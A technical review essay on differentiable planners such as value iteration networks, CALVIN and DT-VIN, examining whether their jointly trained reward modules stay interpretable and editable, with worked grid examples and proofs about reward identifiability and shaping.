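# Differentiable planners with a built-in reward module: does the module keep its meaning under end-to-end training?

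## Agents with a built-in reward module, and what it means for the module to keep its meaning

Some artificial agents choose actions with a neural network that contains a planning algorithm. The planner uses a transition model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, and a reward module, whose output the planner treats as the reward for each step (or, with the sign reversed, as its cost). Examples include value iteration networks, which find routes across maps, and MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari. In many such agents, the planner works on a latent state, a learned internal vector that represents the state of the environment. The reward module is then a reward head, an output layer that takes this vector as input.

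Designers write the planning algorithm and label one module "reward", but they usually let training set the numbers inside it. Often they train end to end (or "jointly"), adjusting all components at once by gradients from a loss on the final output, such as the agent's actions. The module may then learn whatever numbers produce the right output. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, noted that the rewards their network plans with need not be the true rewards of the task.

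### Reward, value and planning

The usual formal description of the agent's problem is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $P(s'|s,a)$ for the probability of each next state, and a reward $R(s,a)$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The Q-value of an action is the same sum when the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy.

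A small example adapted from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this. The grid is a column of five cells. The agent starts in one of the three middle cells, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from the top, and moves up or down one cell at a time. Entering either end cell ends the episode, with a reward of 1 at the bottom and 0 at the top. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best achievable value is 1 in cell 3, 0.9 in cell 2 and 0.81 in cell 1. In cell 2, moving down has a Q-value of 0.9 and moving up has a Q-value of 0.729, because the detour takes two extra moves. With $\gamma = 1$, both moves from cell 2 would have a Q-value of 1, since the agent could still turn round later, so the Q-values would not favour the shorter route.

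The best values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The expression in brackets is the optimal Q-value, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value behaves optimally. Value iteration solves the equation by starting from a guess for $V$, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. From a guess of zero everywhere, the values of cells 1, 2 and 3 become (0, 0, 1) after one sweep, (0, 0.9, 1) after two and (0.81, 0.9, 1) after three, and a fourth sweep changes nothing. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The payoff spreads only one cell further per sweep, so a planner with too few sweeps assigns zero to cells far from the goal.

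### How gradients pass through a planner

Value iteration consists of multiplications, additions and maxima, which all have usable derivatives. For a maximum, the gradient goes to the action with the highest value. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) credits Tamar and colleagues with observing that one can therefore learn the rewards and transitions from data by backpropagation, the standard method for computing how each number in a network affects the loss. A planning algorithm written as network layers in this way is a differentiable planner.

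Suppose that the reward module for the grid stores one number for each move in each cell, and that every number is exactly right. The network turns Q-values into action probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to an expert's move. In cell 1 the expert moves down. The Q-values are 0.81 for down and 0 for up, so the network gives "down" a probability of about 0.69, and the loss falls if that probability rises. The Q-value for down is

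$$Q(1,\text{down}) = R(1,\text{down}) + 0.9\,R(2,\text{down}) + 0.81\,R(3,\text{down})$$

so a gradient step raises all three rewards, in the proportions 1 : 0.9 : 0.81, and lowers the reward for moving up from cell 1. Every one of these numbers was correct before the step. The strongest push falls on the first move down, which in the task pays nothing. A loss that compared the planner's values with the true values would already be at its minimum here and would leave the module alone, so a good deal hangs on which final output the designers choose to train.

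Programs can compute such gradients in two ways. Unrolling treats every sweep as a layer and stores every intermediate set of values. Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022), in *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, trained three planners in this way on mazes up to 49 cells wide, and with larger mazes or more sweeps some of the planners diverged or exceeded 11 gigabytes of memory. Their alternative differentiates the Bellman equation at its solution. If $v^* = f(v^*, r)$ stands for the equation, with $r$ the rewards, then

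$$\frac{\partial v^*}{\partial r} = \Big(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial v^*}\Big)^{-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial r}$$

For ordinary value iteration, the inverse expands into $I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots$, where $P$ here holds the transitions under the best policy. The derivative of a state's value with respect to a reward is therefore the discounted number of times the best plan from that state collects that reward, which gives the factors 1, 0.9 and 0.81 again. The backward pass takes the same amount of computation however many forward sweeps the planner runs. But it needs a nearly converged solution, and Zhao and colleagues saw performance drop when they allowed only about ten forward sweeps.

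With either method, a state's reward receives no direct gradient if none of the plans being compared passes through that state. If the module is a neural network, its output for that state changes only as a side effect of updates made for other states. The gradient also flows back past the reward into earlier parts of the agent. In *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (2017), it flows from the planner into the network that builds the agent's top-down map of its surroundings.

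### Joint training and separate training

The older practice trains each component on its own target. The transition model learns to predict the observed next state, the reward module learns to predict the observed reward, and a planner then uses both. *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (Plaat, Kosters and Preuss, 2020) sorts the field partly along this line, separating explicit planning on given or learned transitions from end-to-end learning of transitions and planning. Separate training ties the word "reward" to a measurable quantity, the module's error against observed rewards. Designers can also keep the joint loss and add a second loss that trains the reward module on observed rewards, which is known as reward grounding.

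Training components separately can lead to worse behaviour, as *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) found in a simple setting. Model predictive control (MPC) computes the sequence of controls with the lowest total cost over a short horizon, carries out the first control, and then computes again. The paper shows how to differentiate through that computation, so that a controller can learn its costs and dynamics by imitating an expert's controls. In one experiment, the expert controlled a pendulum subject to damping and a wind-like force that the learner's equations could not express. Fitting the dynamics to observed next states gave slightly better predictions but worse imitation than fitting them to the imitation loss. So when no setting of a component is exactly right, joint training can improve behaviour by moving the component away from its most accurate setting.

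Joint training can also fail to find a correct solution that exists. In another experiment in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, the learner and expert had the same cost and differed only in their linear dynamics. Of eight runs from random starting points, four recovered the true dynamics and imitated the expert perfectly, while the other four got stuck in local minima with dynamics far from the true ones. Both of these results concern the transition model, but the cost receives the same kind of gradient. The paper's results for the cost were better. On pendulum and cartpole tasks where the learner's equations could match the expert's, the learner recovered the true cost in many cases. However, that cost was only a weighted distance to a goal state, and its few parameters probably leave little room for drift, unlike a reward module with thousands or millions of weights.

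### Why build in a reward module at all

An ordinary policy network, which Tamar and colleagues call reactive, maps an observation straight to an action. It has no component that an engineer can inspect to find the agent's goal, and changing that goal generally requires retraining. A reward module is meant to provide such a component. An engineer can read its output for any state, compare that output with the task's rewards, and edit it. In the grid, moving the reward of 1 from the bottom cell to the top cell and rerunning value iteration sends the agent upwards, with no further training. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* lists the ability to extract the cost and the dynamics and analyse them on their own as an advantage over model-free methods.

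Plan2Explore, one of the systems that Plaat and colleagues describe, illustrates what replaceable rewards can do. The agent first explored simulated robot tasks with no task reward and learned a model of its world. It then received reward functions for standing, walking, running and flipping. Without practice on the tasks, it performed competitively with Dreamer, a related agent that had trained on the task reward from the start. The experimenters knew what the reward functions meant because they had supplied them, but nobody has that assurance about a reward module after joint training.

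In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, asked with a similar motive how deep learning could use a reward function's code other than by evaluating it on samples. Designers often have the intended function as explicit code, but a reinforcement learner normally learns about it only from the rewards it receives. The learner therefore cannot distinguish the intended function from another that agrees with it on those samples and differs elsewhere. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of his question includes two of his candidate answers: placing a differentiable copy of the reward function inside the network during training, and fine-tuning a language model that turns descriptions of reward functions into good actions. He also suggested learning everything that a MuZero-style planner needs except the reward, and writing the reward in explicitly.

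The newsletter's contributors were sceptical. Matthew Barnett guessed that a built-in copy would make a network harder to train. Rohin Shah doubted that intelligent agents will consist of separate planning and reward parts. Even in such an agent, he added, the planner gets only some of the information in the reward function, so its plans could suit any other function that gives the same answers to the planner's queries. Shah's first point is a forecast about architecture, so it doesn't apply to agents whose designers have already separated the parts. His second point does apply to them, and it arguably has more force when the module is learned, because training then constrains the module itself mainly at the states the planner has queried.

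### Three questions about the module

Whether a reward module "keeps its meaning" is really three questions, and they can have different answers for the same agent.

*Does the output match the task's reward?* For states that the agent has visited, one can compare the module's output with the reward received. But a planner also evaluates imagined states, some of which could never occur. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, gives an example from a simple shooting game in which hitting a target in the middle earns a reward of 20. The transition model predicts each pixel from a small neighbourhood around it, fails to account for a bullet just below a target, and so produces a garbled image that the game would never show. A reward function could be correct on every real state and still assign this image any value. Talvitie argues that 20 would be the best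 value for planning, because the same actions would have hit the bullseye in the real game. This suggests that one can check the module on imagined states by running the same actions in the model and in the environment, and comparing the module's output with the environment's reward at each step.

If the module has kept its meaning and someone changes its output, the agent should act as it would if the task's real reward had changed in the same way.

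Agents differ in whether they use the reward module directly when choosing actions. PlaNet, another system in the survey by Plaat and colleagues, has no policy network and searches for action sequences with its learned models, so every choice depends directly on its reward model. Dreamer uses its reward model to train an actor, a network that then picks actions by itself.

Three imaginary agents on the grid show how the answers differ. In each case, the edit moves the reward from the bottom cell to the top one.

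| Agent | Output matches? | Edit works? | Actions depend on module? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rewards, but a separate policy network picks every move | Yes | No | No |
| Every reward doubled, full value iteration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exact rewards, but the planner looks one move ahead and adds values learned before the edit | Yes | No | Yes |

After the edit, the agent that looks one move ahead goes back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever, even though its reward module is correct and the edit has clearly changed its behaviour. In cell 2, it still computes 0.9 for down and 0.729 for up, because neither move reaches an end cell and the stored values predate the edit, so it moves down. In cell 3, it now computes 0 for down and 0.81 for up, so it moves back up. The only safe inference from one question to another is that if an edit changes behaviour in the right way, the actions did depend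 on the module, at least in the states where someone tried the edit.

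## How a value iteration network learns a reward map

Tamar and colleagues designed the value iteration network (VIN) to find routes across maps it was not trained on. It is a convenient first case because its reward module outputs a map that a person can look at, with one reward for every cell.

### From image to action

In the main experiment, the agent can move in eight directions across a grid with randomly placed obstacles. The network's input is a two-channel image of the grid. One channel has a 1 at each obstacle, the other has a 1 at the goal, and all other entries are 0.

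The reward module turns this image into the reward map by convolution, which slides a small filter of learned weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The module first applies 150 filters of 3 × 3 cells, then a 3 × 3 filter that combines their outputs into a single number per cell. A cell's reward can therefore depend only on the 5 × 5 patch around it.

The planner is also a convolution. For each action channel $a$ and each cell $(i,j)$, it computes

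$$Q_a(i,j) = \sum_{k,l \in \{-1,0,1\}} \Big[ W^R_a(k,l)\, R(i+k,\,j+l) + W^V_a(k,l)\, V(i+k,\,j+l) \Big]$$

where $R$ is the reward map, $V$ is the current value map, and $W^R_a$ and $W^V_a$ are learned 3 × 3 filters. Suppose that both filters of a channel are zero except at the position directly above the centre, where the reward filter holds 1 and the value filter holds $\gamma$. The channel then computes $R + \gamma V$ for the cell above, which is the Bellman update for a move up that always succeeds. The maximum over the channels gives the new value map, and the network repeats both steps $K$ times with the same filters. Tamar and colleagues set $K$ to 10, 20 and 36 for grids 8, 16 and 28 cells wide, so that information about the goal could reach every cell.

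The filters don't have to take this form. Their weights need not be probabilities, and rewards and values can spread across the map differently because they have separate filters. The network also has ten channels for eight moves, and none is assigned to a particular move in advance.

After the last repetition, an attention step selects the ten Q-values at the agent's cell. A final layer multiplies them by learned weights and converts the results into probabilities for the eight moves.

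The loss compares these probabilities with the move a shortest-path planner made from the same cell. The training set had 5,000 random grids with seven shortest paths on each. No term in the loss refers to rewards. Even the sign of the map is undetermined, because flipping the signs of both the map and the reward filters leaves every Q-value unchanged. Tamar and colleagues assume only that there is some planning problem whose solution helps with the real task, and they use training to find one.

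### Results on grids and on Mars

Tamar and colleagues compared the VIN with two networks that predict a move directly from the image. One was an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) with five convolution layers, and the other was a fully convolutional network (FCN) whose first filters span the whole map. The table gives the share of test runs in which each network reached the goal without hitting an obstacle, with its share of wrongly predicted moves in brackets.

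| Grid | VIN | CNN | FCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% (0.4%) | 97.9% (2%) | 97.3% (1%) |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3% (5%) | 87.6% (10%) | 88.3% (7%) |
| 28 × 28 | 97% (11%) | 74.2% (13%) | 76.6% (9%) |

On the largest grids, the FCN predicted single moves better than the VIN but reached the goal about 20 percentage points less often. Tamar and colleagues explain that the VIN's errors fall on less important parts of the path. So a low error on single moves is weak evidence that a network plans well, and even weaker evidence about the rewards it plans with.

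In an ablation, each of the $K$ repetitions had its own filters. This network could in principle compute everything the VIN computes, but its success rate on 16 × 16 grids was 95.6%, compared with 99.3% for the VIN. With a fifth of the training data, the gap was wider, at 91.9% against 98.2%.

The VIN can also learn by trial and error. In these experiments the agent received +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step. The VIN solved 90.9% of 8 × 8 test maps and 82.5% of 16 × 16 maps. A CNN solved 86.9% and 33.1%, although it had twice as many training iterations on the larger maps.

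Tamar and colleagues tested a harder perceptual task using overhead photographs of Mars. They laid a 16 × 16 grid over each photograph and counted a cell as an obstacle if its terrain had a slope of 10 degrees or more. The network received the photograph and the goal but no elevation data, so its reward module had to learn to detect steep ground in the image from the expert's paths alone. It succeeded on 84.8% of test cases. A planner that used a separate obstacle classifier, trained on the same photographs with the true obstacle labels, reached 90.3%. Separate training did better here, unlike in the pendulum experiment with a mis-specified model, but the classifier had labels that the VIN lacked.

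### The published reward map

Tamar and colleagues plotted a trained network's reward map for one sample grid. The rewards are very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal, and a slightly negative constant everywhere else. The value map has a peak at the goal and slopes that lead around the obstacles. Lee, Parisotto and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they plotted the map of a VIN they had trained on mazes (*Gated Path Planning Networks*, 2018).

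A person might well write this reward function for the task by hand. It follows the same pattern as the rewards of +1, −1 and −0.01 in the trial-and-error experiments. But the architecture partly explains why the map is so regular. Because each reward depends only on a 5 × 5 patch, all free cells with empty surroundings must get the same number. The module could not have encoded the distance to a remote goal, even if doing so would have lowered the loss. The reward module for Mars is deeper, and the paper shows no reward map for it.

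On a grid where the agent cannot enter obstacles, the obstacles belong in the transition model rather than the reward map, so that a blocked move leaves the agent where it is. The VIN cannot represent them this way because it applies the same filters at every cell. If a channel represents a move to the right, that move succeeds everywhere, including into a wall. Tamar and colleagues note this in a footnote and add that the network still learned to plan successful paths "by appropriately shaping the reward". Lee and colleagues call the large negative reward on walls a workaround.

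Some numbers in the map work like the task's reward, while others stand in for a missing piece of the transition model, which matters to anyone who wants to read or edit the map. Moving the peak at the goal should redirect the planner much as moving the real goal would. But if the agent cannot enter walls, changing the task's reward for standing inside one would not affect how it should behave, whereas raising the same number in the VIN's map to the level of a free cell would make the planner plan routes through the wall as if it were open floor.

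Two of Tamar and colleagues' other designs also make reward harder to distinguish from value. In a hierarchical VIN for large grids, a first planner works on a half-resolution copy of the map, and its value map becomes an extra channel in the reward layer of a second, full-resolution planner. This raised success on 28 × 28 grids from 97% to 98.1% and cut the repetitions from 36 to 16, but the second planner's reward now includes an estimate of value.

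The other design chooses links on Wikipedia, and its reward module scores how well a page matches a query. To save time, Tamar and colleagues first trained the module with no planning steps, then froze the scores and trained the rest of the network with four planning steps. In the first stage, the network chose links using the scores alone, so the scores functioned more like values than rewards.

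### When penalties are too weak

A penalty discourages a move without ruling it out. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* measured how well a VIN had learned to avoid walls after training on 4,000 mazes. In 24.6% of cells, at least one illegal move scored as high as or higher than a legal one. The VIN also tended to get stuck at false peaks in its value map. The mazes were harder than the original grids of Tamar and colleagues, on which the paper reproduced their near-perfect results.

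*Value Propagation Networks* (Nardelli et al., 2018) gives one reason why such penalties fail on larger maps. A penalty has to exceed the value lost by walking around the obstacle, and that loss grows with the map. Suppose that a wall one cell thick separates the agent from a goal worth 1, that $\gamma = 0.9$, and that other steps carry no penalty. If the planner treats the wall as passable, it values the direct route at $0.9 - c$, where $c$ is the penalty. A detour of $L$ moves is worth $0.9^{L-1}$. If the detour takes four moves, any penalty above 0.17 makes the planner take it. If it takes twelve moves, the penalty must exceed 0.59. A network trained only on small maps may therefore have learned a penalty that is too small for larger ones.

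In the Value Propagation network (VProp) of Nardelli and colleagues, a learned module gives each cell a reward for entering, a cost for leaving, and a propagation number $p$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value arriving from neighbouring cells. A cell with $p$ near 0 lets almost no value through, so the network can represent a wall by low propagation as well as by a large cost. Nardelli and colleagues observed that a network trained on maps of limited size may learn either representation, and that the one using a large cost does not carry over to larger maps. They then built MVProp, which spreads only positive rewards, so that low propagation is the only way to represent a wall.

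They trained all three networks by reinforcement learning, with five runs each. MVProp reached the goal on every test map, up to 64 × 64 cells. On maps 16, 32 and 64 cells wide, VProp reached the goal in 94.4%, 68.8% and 53.2% of cases respectively, and their version of the VIN in 63.6%, 15.6% and 4.0%. VProp's results on the two larger sizes differed widely between runs. This would be expected if some runs had learned to block walls and others to penalise them, but the paper prints no learned maps to confirm it.

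In these experiments, hitting a wall gave the agent a reward of -1 and ended the episode, so a penalty on walls matched the task's reward. A network can apparently have wall penalties that look right on the reward map and still plan badly if planning requires the information that walls block movement.

### CALVIN: a separate component for illegal moves

*Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* responds to the failures it measured with a network called CALVIN, which has a component that predicts whether each move is available. For every action except "done", which the agent uses to end the task at the target, CALVIN computes

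$$Q(s,a) = \hat A(s,a) \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'-s\,|\,a)\,\big[\hat R(a,s'-s) + \gamma V(s')\big] + \big(1-\hat A(s,a)\big)\,\hat R_F$$

Here $\hat A$ is the predicted availability of the move, between 0 and 1, and $\hat P$ describes how the agent moves when nothing is in the way. An unavailable move earns the failure reward $\hat R_F$, a single learned number for the whole map, and receives no value from beyond the wall. With this design, the share of cells in which an illegal move scored at least as high as a legal one fell from 24.6% to 1.6%.

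The table shows success rates on unseen 15 × 15 mazes, from training runs that gave more weight to steps near the target. The middle column is for GPPN, the gated network of Lee and colleagues. In the second row, the agent sees only cells near its path and has to explore. In the third, it must also turn to face its direction of travel.

| Task | VIN | GPPN | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole maze visible | 77.5% | 96.6% | 99.7% |
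| Maze partly visible | 1.7% | 11.3% | 92.2% |
| Agent must also turn | 15.2% | 28.5% | 93.7% |

The advantage was much smaller on photographs a robot took indoors. In rooms outside the training set, CALVIN found the target object in 47.6% of trials, the VIN in 45.0% and GPPN in 44.0%, but the variation between runs was too large to rank them.

The new components get their meaning from extra training losses as well as from the architecture. CALVIN adds one loss that fits $\hat P$ to the movements in the expert's paths and another that fits the availability scores to the expert's choices. In the partly visible mazes, removing the availability loss lowered success from 92.2% to 84.1%, and removing the movement loss lowered it to 8.3%. Both losses use only data that a VIN would receive anyway. CALVIN still learns the rewards only from the loss on actions.

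The paper describes CALVIN's rewards and values as fully interpretable, but says the VIN's reward map "does not offer a direct interpretation" because all actions share one map. CALVIN's map avoids the confusion about walls, but the published examples contain other rewards that the task does not give. While the agent is exploring, cells it has not yet seen get high rewards, and once it sees the target, a single peak replaces them. The plotted reward is for the action "done", so one can charitably read the high rewards as estimates that the target may be there. That reading doesn't explain why, when the agent also had to turn, the network gave high rewards to one particular orientation in the unexplored cells. It apparently did so because turning carries little penalty and value could spread from that orientation to the others. Nothing in the task, as the paper describes it, makes one orientation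 better than another.

### Gated networks, which drop the reward from the loop

Lee and colleagues asked whether a path planner needs the structure of value iteration at all. They noted that a VIN is a recurrent network with an unusual update, a convolution followed by a maximum. Their Gated Path Planning Network (GPPN) replaces that update with the one from a long short-term memory, a standard recurrent unit whose learned gates control how much of its previous state it keeps. In their experiments, they also stopped feeding the reward map into every repetition, because it had not helped much in early trials. After the first step, each map cell holds only a vector of hidden numbers, none of which serves as a reward.

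GPPN planned better than the VIN on 15 × 15 mazes. With four directions of movement, it found a shortest path from 99.2% of starting cells, compared with 93.9% for the VIN. With eight directions the figures were 98.8% and 96.3%, and for an agent that drives forward and turns they were 99.3% and 98.4%. GPPN also learned faster and varied less between runs. Lee and colleagues tested whether the VIN's built-in structure would help when training data were scarce, but the VIN fell further behind. With 10,000 training mazes instead of 25,000, GPPN scored 97.8% and the VIN 90.3% in the four-direction task.

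In the ablation by Tamar and colleagues, the VIN's structure helped most with little data. That ablation removed the sharing of weights between repetitions, which GPPN keeps, so GPPN's results need not conflict with it. Perhaps repeating one local update does much more to help a network learn to plan than the particular form of the update, which gives the reward module its role.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that a VIN can perform well without closely matching value iteration. They ran several networks for 20 sweeps and compared them with exact value iteration on the true model. In the four-direction mazes, exact value iteration found the shortest path in 94.2% of cases, presumably because 20 sweeps are too few for the longest routes, and the VIN found it in 85.8%. For the agent that drives and turns, exact value iteration scored 85.1% and the VIN scored 97.8%. If both ran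 for 20 sweeps, as the set-up suggests, the VIN must have been computing something other than value iteration on the true rewards and transitions. One possibility is that it planned over positions alone and left the turns to its final layer, which would shorten the plans. Lee and colleagues had noticed that the VIN did unusually well in this setting, but a preliminary analysis of its weights and rewards did not explain why.

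The comparison also included a Hyper-VIN, which uses the maze's design to predict separate filters for every cell. It could therefore represent walls as blocked moves, and it could have learned exact value iteration. However, it averaged 75.1% in the four-direction mazes, lower than the ordinary VIN, and its results varied a good deal from run to run. As with the controllers that had linear dynamics, training did not reliably find a correct setting.

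### Deeper networks

These averages mostly reflect short routes, because most starting cells in such datasets are close to the goal. In 15 × 15 mazes, the VIN's success rate falls to zero once the shortest path exceeds 30 moves, according to Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*. Longer routes need more repetitions, and a plain VIN with hundreds of them is hard to train. Zhao and colleagues use implicit differentiation to avoid storing all the repetitions. Other recent work keeps all the layers and helps gradients flow through them.

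Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) added connections that skip over blocks of layers, and random exploratory moves inside the planner during training, in *Highway Value Iteration Networks*. Their Highway VIN trains with up to 300 layers. The 5,000-layer network, DT-VIN, comes from largely the same group and also changes the transition model. Like the Hyper-VIN, it computes a separate filter for each cell from the local patch of the maze, so a wall can block movement. A softmax makes each filter's weights positive and sum to one. During training, the loss on actions also applies at every tenth layer, starting from the depth where information about the goal has had time to arrive.

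| Maze and shortest path | VIN | GPPN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 × 35, 100 to 200 moves | 0% | 0.4% | 65.5% | 100.0% |
| 35 × 35, 200 to 300 moves | 0% | 0% | 54.4% | 99.8% |
| 100 × 100, 1,200 to 1,800 moves | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88.7% |

The structure that Lee and colleagues found unnecessary on small mazes seems to matter on long routes, at least when the transition model can represent walls. DT-VIN performed much worse when Wang and colleagues gave it the original filters, which are the same at every cell. Without the softmax, its gradients exploded and it failed on every task, which may also be why the Hyper-VIN trained so badly.

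DT-VIN's reward module is much simpler than the original VIN's. It is a single 1 × 1 convolution, so a cell's reward depends only on whether the cell is a wall and whether it is the goal. The map can therefore contain only three different rewards, one each for free cells, walls and the goal, and cannot encode anything like distances. The network can still represent a wall as a blocked move in the transition filters or as a low reward in the map, and either can give a low loss on actions. Wang and colleagues report success rates, path lengths and computing requirements but not the learned rewards, so it is unclear how the trained network represents walls.

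## Why behaviour alone does not determine the reward, the value and the transitions

Any planner that learns both its rewards and its transitions from actions or values alone has the same kind of freedom that DT-VIN has with walls. For any transition model, even a wrong one, some reward function makes the planner's Q-values exactly right.

### A matching reward for every transition model

Let $Q^*$ be the optimal Q-values of the real task and $V^*(s)$ the largest of them in state $s$. Take any transition model $P'$ and define

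$$r'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P'(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s')$$

Value iteration with $r'$ and $P'$ returns exactly $Q^*$. Substituting $V^*$ into the right-hand side of this model's Bellman equation turns the expression in brackets into $r'(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P'(s'|s,a) V^*(s')$, which equals $Q^*(s,a)$ by the definition of $r'$. Its maximum over the actions is $V^*(s)$, so $V^*$ solves the equation. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma < 1$, so $V^*$ is the only solution and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess.

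The true reward $r$ satisfies the same formula with the true transitions $P$. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

$$r'(s,a) - r(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s'|s,a) - P'(s'|s,a)\big]\, V^*(s')$$

The reward module therefore has to compensate for any future value that the transition model assigns to the wrong states, roughly as the VIN's wall penalties do.

The example task has two states, A and B, and a terminal state G, whose value is always 0. The action "right" moves the agent from A to B and from B to G, while "stay" leaves it where it is. The only reward is 1 for moving from B to G, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The table shows the rewards that match two false models, one in which every action leaves the agent where it is and another in which every action ends the episode.

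| State and action | $Q^*$ | True reward | $r'$ if every action stays put | $r'$ if every action ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| A, stay | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| B, right | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B, stay | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

With the stay-put model, the planner predicts that an agent choosing "right" in A will stay there and collect 0.09 at every step. The discounted total is 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, which is the correct value. A person inspecting these rewards might find them reasonable, since they give a little for moving towards the goal and nothing for staying.

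An edit test, which changes the module's output and checks whether behaviour changes as it should, reveals the problem. If we set $r'$(B, right) to 0, the planner still computes 0.9 for "right" in A and 0.81 for "stay", so the agent still moves right. In the real task, removing that reward would leave no reward to collect, and both actions in A would be worth 0. The planner can also choose wrongly when the actions are not tied. If moving right from A also carried a penalty of 0.05, the agent should stay, but after that further edit the planner still gives "right" a reward of 0.04 and "stay" a reward of 0. The false model and its reward reproduce the Bellman update only for $V^*$, and the edited task has a different value function.

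A loss on all the Q-values cannot rule out these pairs. A loss on state values constrains the planner even less, because it applies only to the best action in each state.

### Sign, scale and shaping

The undetermined sign of a VIN's reward map comes from an exact symmetry. In short form, the update that Tamar and colleagues designed is

$$Q_a = W^R_a * R + W^V_a * V$$

where the star stands for convolution. Replace $R$ by $-R$ and every reward filter $W^R_a$ by $-W^R_a$. The first term stays the same. If both networks start from the same value map, their Q-values agree after the first sweep, so their next value maps agree, and so on through all the sweeps. Every action probability is the same, and so is the loss. The reward module ends in a linear filter, so negating that filter's weights is enough to negate the map.

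With the usual training methods, upside-down maps should be as common as upright ones if the starting weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, because the gradients of the two networks are mirror images too. A penalty on large weights doesn't change this, since both versions have weights of the same size. The two published maps happen to be upright, but anyone reading a new one would have to check the reward filters as well. The network also behaves the same if $R$ is replaced by $cR$ and $W^R_a$ by $W^R_a / c$, for any nonzero $c$, so the scale of the map is arbitrary too.

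Even with fixed filters and correct transitions, a loss on actions does not fully determine the reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every Q-value by it and leaves their order unchanged. If a final layer with learned weights turns Q-values into action probabilities, as in the VIN, that layer can cancel the factor.

Potential shaping, a larger family of changes, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is 0 in terminal states. Along a path, each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels with the next step's $-\Phi(s')$ after discounting, which leaves only $-\Phi$ of the first state. All the Q-values in a state therefore shift by the same amount, so the agent's preferences do not change. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts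 and colleagues (2022) credit Ng and colleagues (1999) with the proof that shaping preserves the optimal policies of every Markov decision process.

Shaping the A–B–G task with $\Phi = V^*$ gives a reward of 0 for moving right from either state, −0.09 for staying in A and −0.1 for staying in B. The module no longer contains the payoff at the goal, although behaviour is the same. Setting the reward for (B, right) to 0 would do nothing, because it is already 0. But subtracting 1 from it, which is the change the real task would undergo, works. Both actions are then worth −1 in B and −0.9 in A, so the agent is indifferent, as it should be. With correct transitions, shaping breaks edits that overwrite a reward but not edits that add to or subtract from it. With the stay-put model, subtracting 1 fails too, since the agent in A still moves right.

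Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an exact account of what a policy leaves open. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. They assume an agent that maximises its reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, which makes it choose every action with some probability. Take any such policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward function makes $\pi$ the best policy and $v$ its value function:

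$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$$

Cao and colleagues take the transitions as known, but their proof holds for any $P$. So a network that learns from actions alone could combine any value function with any transition model, and their formula would give a matching reward. In the A–B–G task, a learner must set four rewards and eight free transition probabilities, but the policy provides only two independent numbers. Even a complete list of Q-values provides only four.

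### When the planning algorithm is unknown too

In all these examples the planner runs value iteration. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They imagine an observer who knows a person's policy perfectly and wants to find the person's reward function. The person's planner, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, may be irrational in unknown ways.

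An observer cannot infer a person's reward function from behaviour without further assumptions, because any policy is compatible with any reward function if the planner ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Watching the person in more environments does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, some reward function compatible with the evidence makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

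Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the person's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward function. Applying the planner to the reward is a short step that turns any compatible pair into the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can also turn the policy into degenerate pairs, whose length is therefore close to the minimum. One such pair combines a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward with a reward of 0 everywhere. Another combines a greedy planner, which looks only at the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. A realistic account of the person's biases and goals is longer, because it contains information that the policy does not. Negating both the planner and the reward in that account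 gives a pair of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite.

They acknowledge that the result depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest description, but they argue that the result holds for reasonable languages.

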